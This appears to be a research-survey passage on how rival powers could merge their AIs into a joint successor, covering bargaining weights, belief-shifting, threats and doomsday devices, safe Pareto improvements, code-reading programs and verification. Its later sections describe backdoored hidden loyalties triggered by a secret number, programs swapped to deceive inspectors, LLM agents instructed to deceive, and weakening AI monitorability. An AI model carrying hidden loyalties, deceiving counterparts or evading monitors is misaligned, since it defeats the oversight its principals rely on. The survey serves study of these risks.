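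Gilboa and colleagues give another example, in which two gentlemen can fight a duel or back down. Each scores winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, each man's expected score from the duel is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, so both want to fight. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society has no reason to endorse this choice just because it is unanimous, since it depends on contradictory beliefs. They borrow the term "spurious unanimity" for such cases.

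One proposed remedy is for the group to follow a unanimous preference only when all its members agree on the probabilities involved. The group then combines its members' utilities in one weighted sum and their beliefs in another. This is essentially the merged agent Dai's AIs turned down.

Unlike two duellists, whom a society can overrule, two rival powers deciding whether to merge have no authority above them. They will judge the contract by their own beliefs when they sign it, so Critch and Russell's version of Pareto-optimality is the better guide to what they would accept. The objection still matters for what happens afterwards, because at least one party is likely to get less than it expected.

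Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) offer a less restrictive test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. A deal passes if everyone it affects prefers it, and if they would all still prefer it under some single shared belief. For example, an entrepreneur who is 90% sure of success can sell half the profits to an investor who puts the chance at 30%, because both would want the deal at either probability. The cake bet fails when the alternative is an even split, but an even split passes when the alternative is a fight that would ruin most of the cake. Rivals could therefore merge to avoid a war and leave out the bets, but they would give up the extra gains that might have persuaded a reluctant party to sign.

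### Three signals in a row

A joint successor that ran for a long time might settle many such bets. Suppose it receives three independent signals, and for each one Alice gives a particular reading a 90% chance and Bob gives it 10%. If all three readings are the ones Alice expected, she had given that result a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729, and Bob had given it 0.1³ = 0.001. If their weights started out equal, the ratio is now 729 to 1, and Bob has less than 0.14% of the total.

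How much Bob loses in practice depends on the utility functions. If each party's utility is the square root of its share of the universe, Bob's share falls from half to about one part in 530,000.

Bob can regain weight only if he and Alice disagree again and his predictions turn out better than hers. Admitting his mistake isn't enough, because if they then agree on everything, they will give the same probability to each new observation and the ratio will stay at 729 to 1.

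Economic models of markets produce the same pattern. Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, who survives in the long run depends only on people's beliefs and how heavily they discount the future. In the kind of market that *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) analyses, a trader whose beliefs are closer to the truth than everyone else's ends up with all the wealth.

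Blume, Cogley and colleagues asked in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (2015) whether this result is good for the people involved. When people disagree, an allocation that gives everyone something and is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs can't also be Pareto-optimal by the true probabilities, whatever those are. If everyone discounts the future equally, an allocation that is optimal by the true probabilities and leaves nobody out from the start never lets anyone's consumption dwindle to nothing. They see this as an argument for some limits on trading, although which limits help depends on the true probabilities, which regulators don't know.

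### Stating beliefs honestly

Critch and Russell assume that the parties' priors are common knowledge, so each party knows the other's prior, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. They also assume that each has already taken the other's opinion into account and still disagrees. They call this assumption critical, and it is hard to meet for rivals that hide much of their work. If Alice knows that Bob has seen data she hasn't, she should treat his confidence as evidence and revise her own view. Critch suggests that she might trade some of her weight for his information, but leaves open how the trade would work.

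The parties may also lie about their beliefs, which Critch lists as an unsolved problem. A referee of a later paper on the theorem was more optimistic, arguing that a party has an interest in supplying a model that predicts well (reviews published by NIPS, 2018).

The cake example shows that this interest isn't always enough. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob reports his beliefs truthfully, but Alice pretends to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, the weights become 5 to 1 in her favour and she gets the whole cake. If it is green, the weights become 5 to 9, which is close enough for the robot to cut the cake in half. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, up from 27. Bob expects only 18, so he would probably ask for a larger starting weight. Alice's lie works best if they have fixed the weights before they state their beliefs.

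A party with access to the agent's surroundings has a cruder option. If Alice bakes the cake, she can make sure it is red. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case where the parties keep some control over the system after building it.

Another referee doubted that people would or could state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work, and thought they might prefer a fair deal to a Pareto-optimal one. Economists are still working on how to combine vaguer beliefs. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), for example, each person can treat every probability between 0.2 and 0.8 as plausible. Governments would probably find a range like that easier to give than the single number that the formula for shifting weights requires.

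### What the losing party sees

In the later paper, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that follows the theorem and placed it on a grid representing a frozen lake. Party 1 wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed that every move would succeed. Party 2 wanted it to reach another and believed that it had a 20% chance of slipping on each move.

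In the first run, the ice was not slippery. The agent set off toward party 2's goal, but after eight successful moves it turned around and went to party 1's. Each success was 1.25 times as likely under party 1's beliefs as under party 2's, so eight in a row multiplied party 1's weight relative to party 2's by about six. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. Party 1 had given that event a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero permanently.

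Desai, Critch and Russell worried that losing parties "may be tempted to end cooperation". To track the loser's prospects, they ran 100 simulations from each point on the agent's path, assuming the loser's beliefs were true. In the first run, party 2's prospects looked good until the agent turned, and then fell sharply. In the second, party 1's prospects collapsed after one move. The experiment is a small demonstration that the agent behaves as the formula predicts. It can't show how a real government would react, but it suggests that the loser may get little warning.

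### Why restraint can fade

None of these papers discusses mutual restraint, but the formula implies that if restraint enters the merged agent's objective only as something one party wants, the agent will give it less weight whenever that party's weight falls.

Suppose A and B build a merged agent with equal weights, and it has to decide whether to extend a pause on claiming resources in space. A scores extending the pause at 10 and ending it at 0, while B scores extending it at 0 and ending it at 6. The weighted scores are 5 for extending and 3 for ending, so the pause continues. Then one signal arrives that B thought nine times as likely as A did. The weights become 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, which changes the scores to 1 for extending and 5.4 for ending, and the agent starts claiming resources.

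The signal may be unrelated to space or the reasons for the pause, just as the colour of the cake didn't matter to Alice and Bob. A could be right about the danger of expanding and still lose the pause because it made a bad forecast about something else. The formula protects A in one respect, because it uses the probabilities that each party assigned given the agent's actual actions. If A predicted that a disaster would happen only if the pause ended, A loses no weight when the pause continues and no disaster occurs.

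A party that has lost most of its weight in the merged goals has a strong reason to leave. Critch and Russell note that better contracts help only if the parties still uphold them after the bets are settled. A could not prevent the pause from ending unless it kept some independent power, but then it might use that power as soon as the evidence began to count against its view, and the original commitment problem would return.

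A hard constraint, by contrast, removes options from the agent. If the contract forbids the agent to claim any resources in space before a certain date, the agent must choose among the remaining actions even if the weights shift to 729 to 1 or further. This is an advantage of a treaty-bound agent, or of a merged agent with treaty clauses built in. But the rule would still apply if both parties came to regret it, unless the contract let them change it.

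The parties could also set a minimum weight. A floor of 10% would leave the cake bet intact and stop the three signals from pushing the ratio beyond 9 to 1. It would keep Bob from losing nearly everything, but it wouldn't preserve the pause in the example above, which ends at exactly 9 to 1. The parties would need a constraint to prevent something that must not happen even once.

The parties may see little need for either protection when they sign. Under his prior, Bob sees a one in a thousand chance that all three signals will go against him, and Alice is just as confident that they won't all go against her. An outsider who thought each signal was a fair coin toss would see a one in four chance that one of them ends up at a 729 to 1 disadvantage.

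## Deciding how much weight each party gets

Every method of combining goals needs starting terms, such as a pair of weights or the odds for drawing weights by lot. The rivals have to bargain over these terms before the joint successor exists, so it can't help them choose. The terms each side can insist on depend largely on what it would get if the talks failed.

### Dividing the gains from avoiding a war

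Suppose A and B are contesting 100 units of resources, and each values every unit equally. If they fight, the war destroys 20 units and the winner takes the remaining 80. A wins with probability 0.7, so war gives A 0.7 × 80 = 56 units on average and B 0.3 × 80 = 24. These payoffs are the disagreement point. A merger saves the 20 units, and both sides prefer it to war if A's share is between 56 and 76.

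In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one deal from such a range. The Nash solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If A's share is $x$, that product is

$$(x-56)(100-x-24)$$

It is largest when $x$ is 66, so A gets 66 and B gets 34. Each ends up with 10 more than it would expect from war.

Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The deal must be Pareto-optimal. Two sides in identical positions must get the same. Changing the scale or zero point of either side's utility function must not change the deal. Removing deals that the two sides wouldn't have chosen must not change it either. A fair-minded arbitrator might accept all four conditions, but a tough negotiator need not settle for half the gains. Some models therefore add a separate number for bargaining power. In *Human-AI Mutualism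 Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), for example, this number shifts the split between people and an AI towards the AI.

As with Alexander's paperclips and thumbtacks, a 66–34 split doesn't mean weights of 0.66 and 0.34 in a sum. The contract could instead state the shares directly or use them as exponents in a product. If each side's utility were the square root of its share, the Nash split would be about 68–32, and a merged agent with weights of about 0.59 and 0.41 would produce it.

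### Why a merger can reward threats

In the original example, A's Nash share is 50 plus half the amount by which A's war payoff exceeds B's. A can therefore raise its share by making war better for itself or worse for B, even if no war happens.

| What changes before the talks | War gives A and B | Nash split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56, 24 | 66–34 |
| A arms and raises its chance of winning to 0.8 | 64, 16 | 74–26 |
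| A stops caring about the destruction | 70, 24 | 73–27 |
| A will destroy everything if it loses | 56, 0 | 78–22 |
| B will destroy everything if it loses | 0, 24 | 38–62 |
| Either side will destroy everything if it loses | 0, 0 | 50–50 |

Arming gains A 8 units, so it is worthwhile if it uses fewer than 8. Suppose it uses 7. If B can make the same improvement with the same 7 units, both will arm, and the odds will return to where they started. They then split the resources 66–34, but after subtracting what each used on weapons, A has 59 and B has 27. The merger would have left each side 10 units better off than war, and each has used 7 of those 10 to prepare for war. Neither can stop arming alone without losing another unit, because A would get 58 if only B armed, and B would get 26 if only A armed.

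In the third row, A values a damaged prize as highly as an intact one. This gives A less to fear from war, so B has to offer it more. A government could try to fake this attitude or build an AI negotiator that really has it.

Threats of total destruction change the split most, and they help the weaker side more than the stronger one. B usually loses the war, so its promise to destroy everything after a defeat takes away nearly all of A's reason to fight. If A believes the threat and they reach a deal, B loses nothing by making it. If the talks fail, the war may destroy all 100 units instead of 20. The rivals could agree to ignore any weapons or threats that appeared after a certain date, but a side that had become stronger since then would have little reason to accept.

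### When both sides demand 60%

Talks can fail even when both sides would accept many of the same deals. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both might lock in the demand before discovering that together they have asked for 120%.

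This can happen even when neither AI is careless. In the war example, suppose A could settle for 66 or lock in a demand for 72. If B hasn't committed to anything yet, it will accept the remaining 28, because war would give it only 24. If B has already locked in a high demand, they fight, and A gets 56 on average. A does better on average by gambling if the chance that B hasn't committed is above 62.5%. The same threshold applies to B if it considers demanding 40 instead of 34. If each is 70% sure that the other hasn't committed, both will gamble, and their demands will add up to 112.

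DiGiovanni doubts that the AIs would always want to solve this with conditional commitments, such as demanding 60% unless the other side has already done the same. An AI that visibly backs down when demands clash invites the other to demand more.

In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni describes a case where Alice registers her bargaining program on a trusted server and Bob can read it before he chooses his own. If Alice's program can tell whether Bob looked, he may prefer to commit without looking, even though this risks a conflict. Alice might have her program demand more if he looked, since someone who checks her demands first is probably planning to adapt to them.

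Two very capable AIs may not reason their way to the same fair split. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* finds no strong reason to expect that they would, and Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that even arbitrarily capable agents may have different priors. A clash isn't inevitable, but this does mean that the ability to make binding commitments, which a joint successor depends on, can also cause negotiations over that successor to fail.

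### Improvements that don't require agreement on a fair split

Agreeing on a split is even harder when the two sides disagree about who would win, as Japan and Russia did in 1904. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin to decide who does. They may also feign confidence to get a better deal.

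A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained, so it avoids the question of who is right. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea grew out of unpublished work by the researcher Caspar Oesterheld in 2016.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand the desert or yield it, and each can send an army or only its leader. A country that sends an army can invade one that doesn't, so both will send one. The scores for the remaining choices are below, with Aliceland's first.

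| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, and neither parliament knows what the commissions will choose. Both parliaments could tell their commissions to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it scored −3. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. The commissions then face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, the real result is a quarrel between two unarmed leaders, which the countries score at 1 each. The other three outcomes keep their scores.

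The parliaments don't need to know how likely a clash is. If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, war would break out one time in 16, and the new instructions would raise each country's average score from 0.75 to 1. If the commissions never clashed, the instructions would change nothing.

The argument assumes that the commissions never pick an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a commission that knows a clash is harmless might make demands it would never have made if they risked a real war.

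In Aliceland's case, a harmless version of every outcome was already available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld cover more cases by adding payments. In their version of Chicken, the drivers score −9 each if neither swerves and 3 each if both do. If only the second driver swerves, the first scores 5 and the second scores 1. The drivers agree to play a symbolic version on paper instead, in which each new score is half the old one plus 2.5. They now score −2 each if neither swerves, 4 each if both do, and 5 and 3 if only the second does. The incentives keep the same structure, and each outcome leaves both drivers at least as well off as it did in the original game.

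The extra value comes from an option the second driver would never normally take, a full concession worth 8 to the first driver and 0 to the second. If the paper result is 5 and 3, the second driver concedes and the first pays 3 in return. In randomly generated games, payments made these improvements larger and much more frequent. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players sell bets on the result to outsiders, which works in almost any game where the players' total payoff isn't fixed. Two dominant powers might struggle to find an outsider rich enough to take the other side of such a bet.

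### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni's agenda applies the same approach to rivals designing a successor. A and B negotiate how much each side's values will count in the successor, and each will attempt a takeover if they fail to agree. They submit bargaining programs to a server at the same time. A's program demands 50% whatever happens. B's demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off.

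Each side could wrap its program in a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other side has also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, it acts exactly as the original program would have.
2. If so, it makes the same demand as the original program.
3. If the demands clash, it proposes an outcome that both sides prefer to the clash.
4. If the proposals match, both sides carry them out. Otherwise, the original programs take over again.

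In this case, both programs propose a takeover contest without doomsday devices. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, so they still fail to create a joint successor, and one may end up ruling the other. But if the contest resembles the earlier war, they get 56 and 24 on average instead of nothing.

A lottery would be better because it would also avoid the fight. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, suggest one that gives a disputed territory to each side with the probability that it would have won a war. In the 100-unit example, the two sides would get 70 and 30 on average, because the lottery destroys nothing. Rivals designing a merged agent could choose its weights by a lottery with the same odds.

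Surrogate goals deal with threats in a similar way. One side gives its successor an extra goal that the side doesn't care about, and the successor gives in to threats against that goal slightly more readily than to threats against its maker's real interests. Anyone who wants concessions then has a reason to threaten the extra goal instead, and carrying out that threat does little real harm.

### What would persuade each side to take part

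Both sides are better off if both use renegotiation programs, but that doesn't guarantee that either will want to. With the threat of the doomsday device removed, A might raise its demand from 50% to 70%, as a driver with good insurance might take more risks. B would then regret its offer. DiGiovanni suggests that B should join only if A demands the same share it would have demanded had B stayed out.

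A stricter test compares A's demand with the one A would have made if it had known in advance that B would stay out. Suppose A demands 60% whether or not B joins, but chose that figure because it expected B to join and would otherwise have asked for 50%. A passes the first test, since its demand doesn't change with B's decision, but fails the stricter one. Researchers haven't settled which test B should insist on.

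DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a party always has reason to use a renegotiation program if it is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so. The party gets what it would have got anyway if the proposals don't match, and at least that much if they do.

The two sides still have to propose the same thing. A might accept only a lottery at 70–30 odds while B insists on 50–50, which brings back the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program offer a set of outcomes and choose one that appears in both sets. Each side can safely include outcomes that give the other side no more than it would have got by giving in completely, since these don't reward it for holding out. If both do this, each is sure to get at least as much as it would in the efficient deal it likes least.

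In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting, each on behalf of a different person. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get 0. The method guarantees each person at least 1.

The guarantee is much weaker in the 100-unit example. The efficient deal that B likes least gives A everything, so B is guaranteed only zero, which is less than the 24 it gets on average from an ordinary war. The method would therefore rule out a doomsday device that both sides consider worse than surrender, but not the war.

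The proofs also assume that both sides commit at the same time and can check how the other's program would have behaved in other circumstances. DiGiovanni says the published algorithm needs repair because it offers the fallback even to a side that has begun to bargain harder. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relaxes one requirement by using promises that the other side can check only afterward, which seems closer to what governments could manage.

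Early decisions might also make these methods impossible to use. If developers forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval, it can't adopt a surrogate goal after a war has killed everyone who could approve one. The research is still early, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) attributes slow progress to the group's very limited capacity.

### Signing before anyone knows who would win

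Safe Pareto improvements make a failed negotiation less harmful, but they don't determine how the two sides should divide the 100 units. Negotiating early might make that easier. Fin Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) compares a power-sharing deal to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from signing a policy against lightning, but only before lightning strikes. Similarly, the United States and China could both gain from agreeing to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise take nearly everything.

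Moorhouse imagines that the winner of an AI race would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would keep 1. Each power's utility is the logarithm of what it controls, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. With even odds, each power would be as happy with a guaranteed 100 units as with the race. After both get that minimum, the surplus from a deal is 9,800 units.

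A square-root utility function gives a less extreme test. Suppose the winner takes all 100 units and the contest destroys nothing, so the only reason for a deal is dislike of risk. If A wins with probability $p$, its expected utility from the contest is $10p$. A guaranteed $100p^2$ units would give it the same utility, so that is the least it would accept. B's minimum is likewise $100(1-p)^2$. Subtracting both minimums from 100 leaves a surplus of $200p(1-p)$. The last column shows the surplus with Moorhouse's logarithmic utility functions, as a percentage of all resources.

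| A's chance of winning | A's minimum | B's minimum | Surplus (square root) | Surplus (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 98% |
| 0.7 | 49 | 9 | 42 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 81 | 1 | 18 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 98 | 0.01 | 2 | 9% |

On average, news shrinks the surplus, even though some news brings the odds closer together and raises it. If A's chance is 0.7 and the next piece of news will move it to either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability, the surplus will become 50 or 18, for an average of 34, down from 42. Moorhouse proves the general result for the logarithmic case, as long as both powers share an estimate and update it correctly.

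A late deal can still be worth making. Suppose the odds are even today but will soon move to 0.9 for one side or the other. If the two sides sign now, each gets 50. If they wait for the news and then use the Nash solution, the stronger side gets about 92 and the weaker side about 8. Before the news, an even chance of 92 or 8 is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 39. With no deal, the contest is worth 25 to each side. Waiting therefore loses a little under half of the gain from an early deal.

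The side that is ahead may still prefer to wait. In Moorhouse's example, the United States has an 80% chance of winning and the two powers always divide the surplus evenly. The United States would get about 58% of the resources today. If its chance were about to move to either 70% or 90%, it could expect about 61% on average by waiting. China would lose from the delay, so it has a reason to offer better terms now. Both powers would prefer an immediate 62–38 split to waiting.

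All of this depends on how much the rivals dislike risk. If every unit is worth the same to them, as in the war example at the start, the surplus is the 20 units that war would destroy, whatever the odds. They then lose nothing on average by waiting, provided they sign before fighting. The more they care about avoiding a total loss, the more they lose by waiting.

Dislike of risk can also make a deal possible when both sides are overconfident. With square-root utility, two rivals who each think they have a 70% chance of winning would each need at least 49 of the 100 units, so a deal is barely possible. At 75%, each would need more than 56 units, so no deal is possible. With Moorhouse's logarithmic utility, an even split would satisfy both powers even if each put its own chance of winning at 92%.

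The bigger difficulty is the commitment problem again. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9 after a 50–50 deal, the contest becomes worth as much to A as a guaranteed 81 units, which gives A a reason to break the deal. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* presents a shorter version of the argument, and one commenter on it objected that powerful parties have often dishonoured such deals. Someone replying to a forum copy of the piece suggested that the most valuable early deal would be for the United States and China to build a joint "consensus" superintelligence.

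Moorhouse also considers a jointly built enforcer, caps on what anyone can sign away, and deals that expire after a set period. An expiry date limits the damage from bad terms, but it also gives both sides a reason to race for a stronger position before they renegotiate. A permanent deal would remove that reason if it held, but the rivals would have to sign it while the technology for enforcing it was still largely untested. They could agree on the shares now and build the enforcer later, but until it was working, whichever side pulled ahead could still abandon the deal.

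## Checking what the new agent will do

Neither side should hand power to a joint successor until it knows what the successor will do with that power. In arguing for mergers, Dai assumes that the two sides can check this far more easily while building a new AI than for an existing one.

### Why a new agent might be easier to check

Suppose B shows A the code of an AI that B already uses. A can read the code but can't tell whether B's computers run it. B may also have other AIs that it hasn't mentioned, and it could replace the one it showed as soon as the inspection ends. Building a new agent together avoids many of these problems, because both sides can watch the work from the first line of code and can choose a design that is easy to check, even if it is less capable.

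Dai's comparison seems right, but the easier task could still be very hard. Each side has at least five things to check.

| What to check | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Objective | The agent pursues something slightly different from what the contract specifies |
| Training process | One side slips in data that teaches the agent to favour it |
| Hidden loyalties | The agent behaves well until one side sends it a secret signal |
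| Stability | The agent's goals change as it learns, rewrites itself or builds its own successor |
| Identity | The agent that receives the power isn't the one that both sides inspected |

The sides can most easily check that the installed agent is the one they inspected. Standard software can turn a file of any size into a short fingerprint that changes if any character in the file changes. Each side can use its own software to compare the fingerprints of the inspected and installed copies. They would also have to inspect the chips and data centres to be sure that the machines run that copy and nothing else.

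Joint construction helps less with stability. Dai thought one check would be enough, which is plausible for a fixed program but less so for an agent that keeps learning.

Testing is a poor way to find hidden loyalties. Suppose the agent switches sides when it reads one particular 20-digit number. If inspectors try a billion random 20-digit numbers, their chance of finding it is about one in a hundred billion, but the side that planted the number could use it the day after the handover.

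How sure each side must be that the new agent is honest depends on its alternatives. In the payoff table for the AI race, A scores a mutual pause at 3, a race at 1 and submission to B at 0. Suppose an honest successor would give A the 3 and a successor secretly loyal to B would give it 0. If A's only alternative is to race, it should accept a successor if it thinks the chance of honesty is more than one in three. If A could instead have an ordinary treaty with inspectors that was worth 2.7 to it, it would need to be more than 90% sure. Rough checks might therefore be enough for a joint successor to be better than an all-out race, but not better than a fairly reliable treaty.

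### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied an ideal case in which each side can read exactly what the other will run. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced one version in *Program Equilibrium*, in which players submit computer programs instead of choosing actions. A shared computer runs the programs, and each program can read the other's text. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

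Suppose A and B play the race game once, and both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, race." The texts match, so both hold back and get 3. If A submits anything else, B's program races and A gets at most 1. The same is true for B, so neither side gains by switching, even though nobody can punish a cheat later. Fearon's gunslingers could also have avoided fighting if each had been able to read the other's mind this accurately.

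Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions, possibly at random, as long as each gets at least what it could secure no matter what the other did. In the race game, that minimum is 1, so A and B could settle on a program under which B always holds back and A races half the time, giving them average payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5. The two sides still have to choose among the many bargains that reading each other's code makes enforceable.

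*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that requiring identical text makes cooperation fragile, because two programs with the same logic would fail to cooperate if their programmers had written them slightly differently. The paper proposes an alternative called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot will never cooperate with a program that defects against it.

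Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is less obvious, since each is looking for a proof about the other. If they tried to simulate each other instead, they could run forever. Their argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic that applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P.

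Let P be the statement that A's FairBot and B's FairBot both hold back. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. Then there is a proof that A's program holds back, and another that B's does.
3. A's program finds the proof about B's program, so it holds back. B's program does the same.
4. P is therefore true if there is a proof of P, and the formal system can itself prove this.
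5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. Both programs find the proof, and both hold back.

This works even if A and B use different programming languages. It also works for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. They prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. In the race game, PrudentBot would race against a power that had stopped unconditionally in the hope that others would follow.

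All of these results assume that each program sees an accurate copy of the other, but when B shows A some code, A has no guarantee that it is accurate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) considers players who can always swap their programs for ones that look the same to the opponent but act differently. It proves that the stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices of program) are then the same as if nobody could read any code, so in the race game both sides race. Duclaux and colleagues note that a program can also pass every test and still do anything on other inputs, so tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game.

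They also measured the effect of partial transparency. Eight simple programs played the prisoners' dilemma with imperfect information about one another, and each cooperated only if its confidence in its opponent reached a set threshold. At a threshold of 50%, full cooperation became possible once information about the opponent's behaviour had removed 14% of the uncertainty about which program it was. At 80%, the information had to remove 48%. At 100%, only full transparency was enough.

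The exact numbers depend on the eight programs, but the pattern is a problem for rivals in an AI race. A side that could lose everything by trusting wrongly will want to be very confident, so it will need to see nearly everything.

### Language models as players

Until recently, practical programs were bad at reading each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

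Language models are much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoners' dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code didn't reveal the strategies' names, and 84% when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better. But these strategies came from a public library, and their programmers weren't trying to fool a suspicious reader.

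Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents, all using Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. The agents could read their opponent's last program before writing the next one. Each match lasted ten rounds of rewriting, and the researchers ran every pairing ten times in two games, the repeated prisoners' dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. They told some agents to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it would help.

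Only the agents told to deceive made much use of feints, which are pieces of code meant mainly to mislead the opponent, and they didn't score much higher than their opponents. The researchers also simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the prisoners' dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. Readable code made deception less rewarding than one might fear, but didn't reliably eliminate it.

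Glass replaced the code with plain language, which is closer to how states write treaties. Nine short documents each described a strategy for deciding whether to share a sum of money with another player or keep it all. For each pair, Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the first player would do. All seven strategies that took account of the other player's document refused to share with the one that always kept everything, and only the strategy that always shared did share with it.

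Conditional cooperation did best in this tournament, but cooperating also required little sacrifice, since receiving one share made up for giving about five. A power that wrongly trusted its rival in an AI race would have no similar gain to offset its loss. Glass also notes that a language model can misread a cooperative strategy, whereas a program that relies on proofs would fail to find a proof.

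Some models will cooperate on much weaker evidence than an opponent's full strategy. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoners' dilemma and sampled each decision ten times. With no information about the other player, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. The researchers then told the models how similar the two players were, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% but always cooperated by the time the score reached 60% to 80%.

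Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even when the scores were random noise. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%. Both behaviors would be undesirable in an AI that had to judge a rival's promises, because the decision depends little on the quality of the evidence.

### Networks without a readable goal

FairBot is easy to reason about because its whole decision rule fits in a few lines. Today's leading AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from a vast collection of numbers that training has adjusted. Nobody can read a utility function off those numbers.

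People on LessWrong have objected to the idea that AIs could easily merge. One commenter argued that even if very advanced AIs act as though they maximise utility, the utility function might be inside a network in a form that is hard to write down. Coordination might then be harder for AIs than for humans, because an AI that can copy itself anywhere is difficult to punish for breaking a promise, and AIs may differ so much in their goals and ways of thinking that they can't predict each other. According to another comment, merging AIs without explicit utility functions is not much more plausible than merging humans.

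One reply was that two AIs don't need to write down their utility functions. They could isolate the parts of their networks that score outcomes, then build an agent that maximises a weighted average of the two scores. They would probably still have to look inside those parts to agree on the weights, because utilities have no natural scale.

The scoring part might be too entangled with the rest of a network to separate. In that case, according to the reply, AIs with separable goals might outcompete the others because they could merge. This is speculative. Networks that nobody can fully interpret have done extremely well so far, and the benefits of merging would have to outweigh whatever made them succeed.

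A different reply did not use utility functions. Two AIs could negotiate a compromise between their values and jointly build a successor with those values, in whatever form. AIs that improve themselves might also eventually develop explicit goals, because such goals would protect them from manipulation and gradual changes in their values. According to the same reply, AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, would find both steps easier, which would be bad for everyone else.

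The second reply preserves the idea of a joint successor, but it loses much of what made Dai's third AI easy to check. The two sides could agree on every document in the training data, watch all of the training and still not know what goals the network had learned.

### What developers could check in 2026

Developers face a milder form of this problem with their own models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitorability as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the usual method is to have one leading AI review another's actions and written reasoning about its plans.

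This method depends on the AI putting its important reasoning into words and on the monitor understanding what it sees. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they expected.

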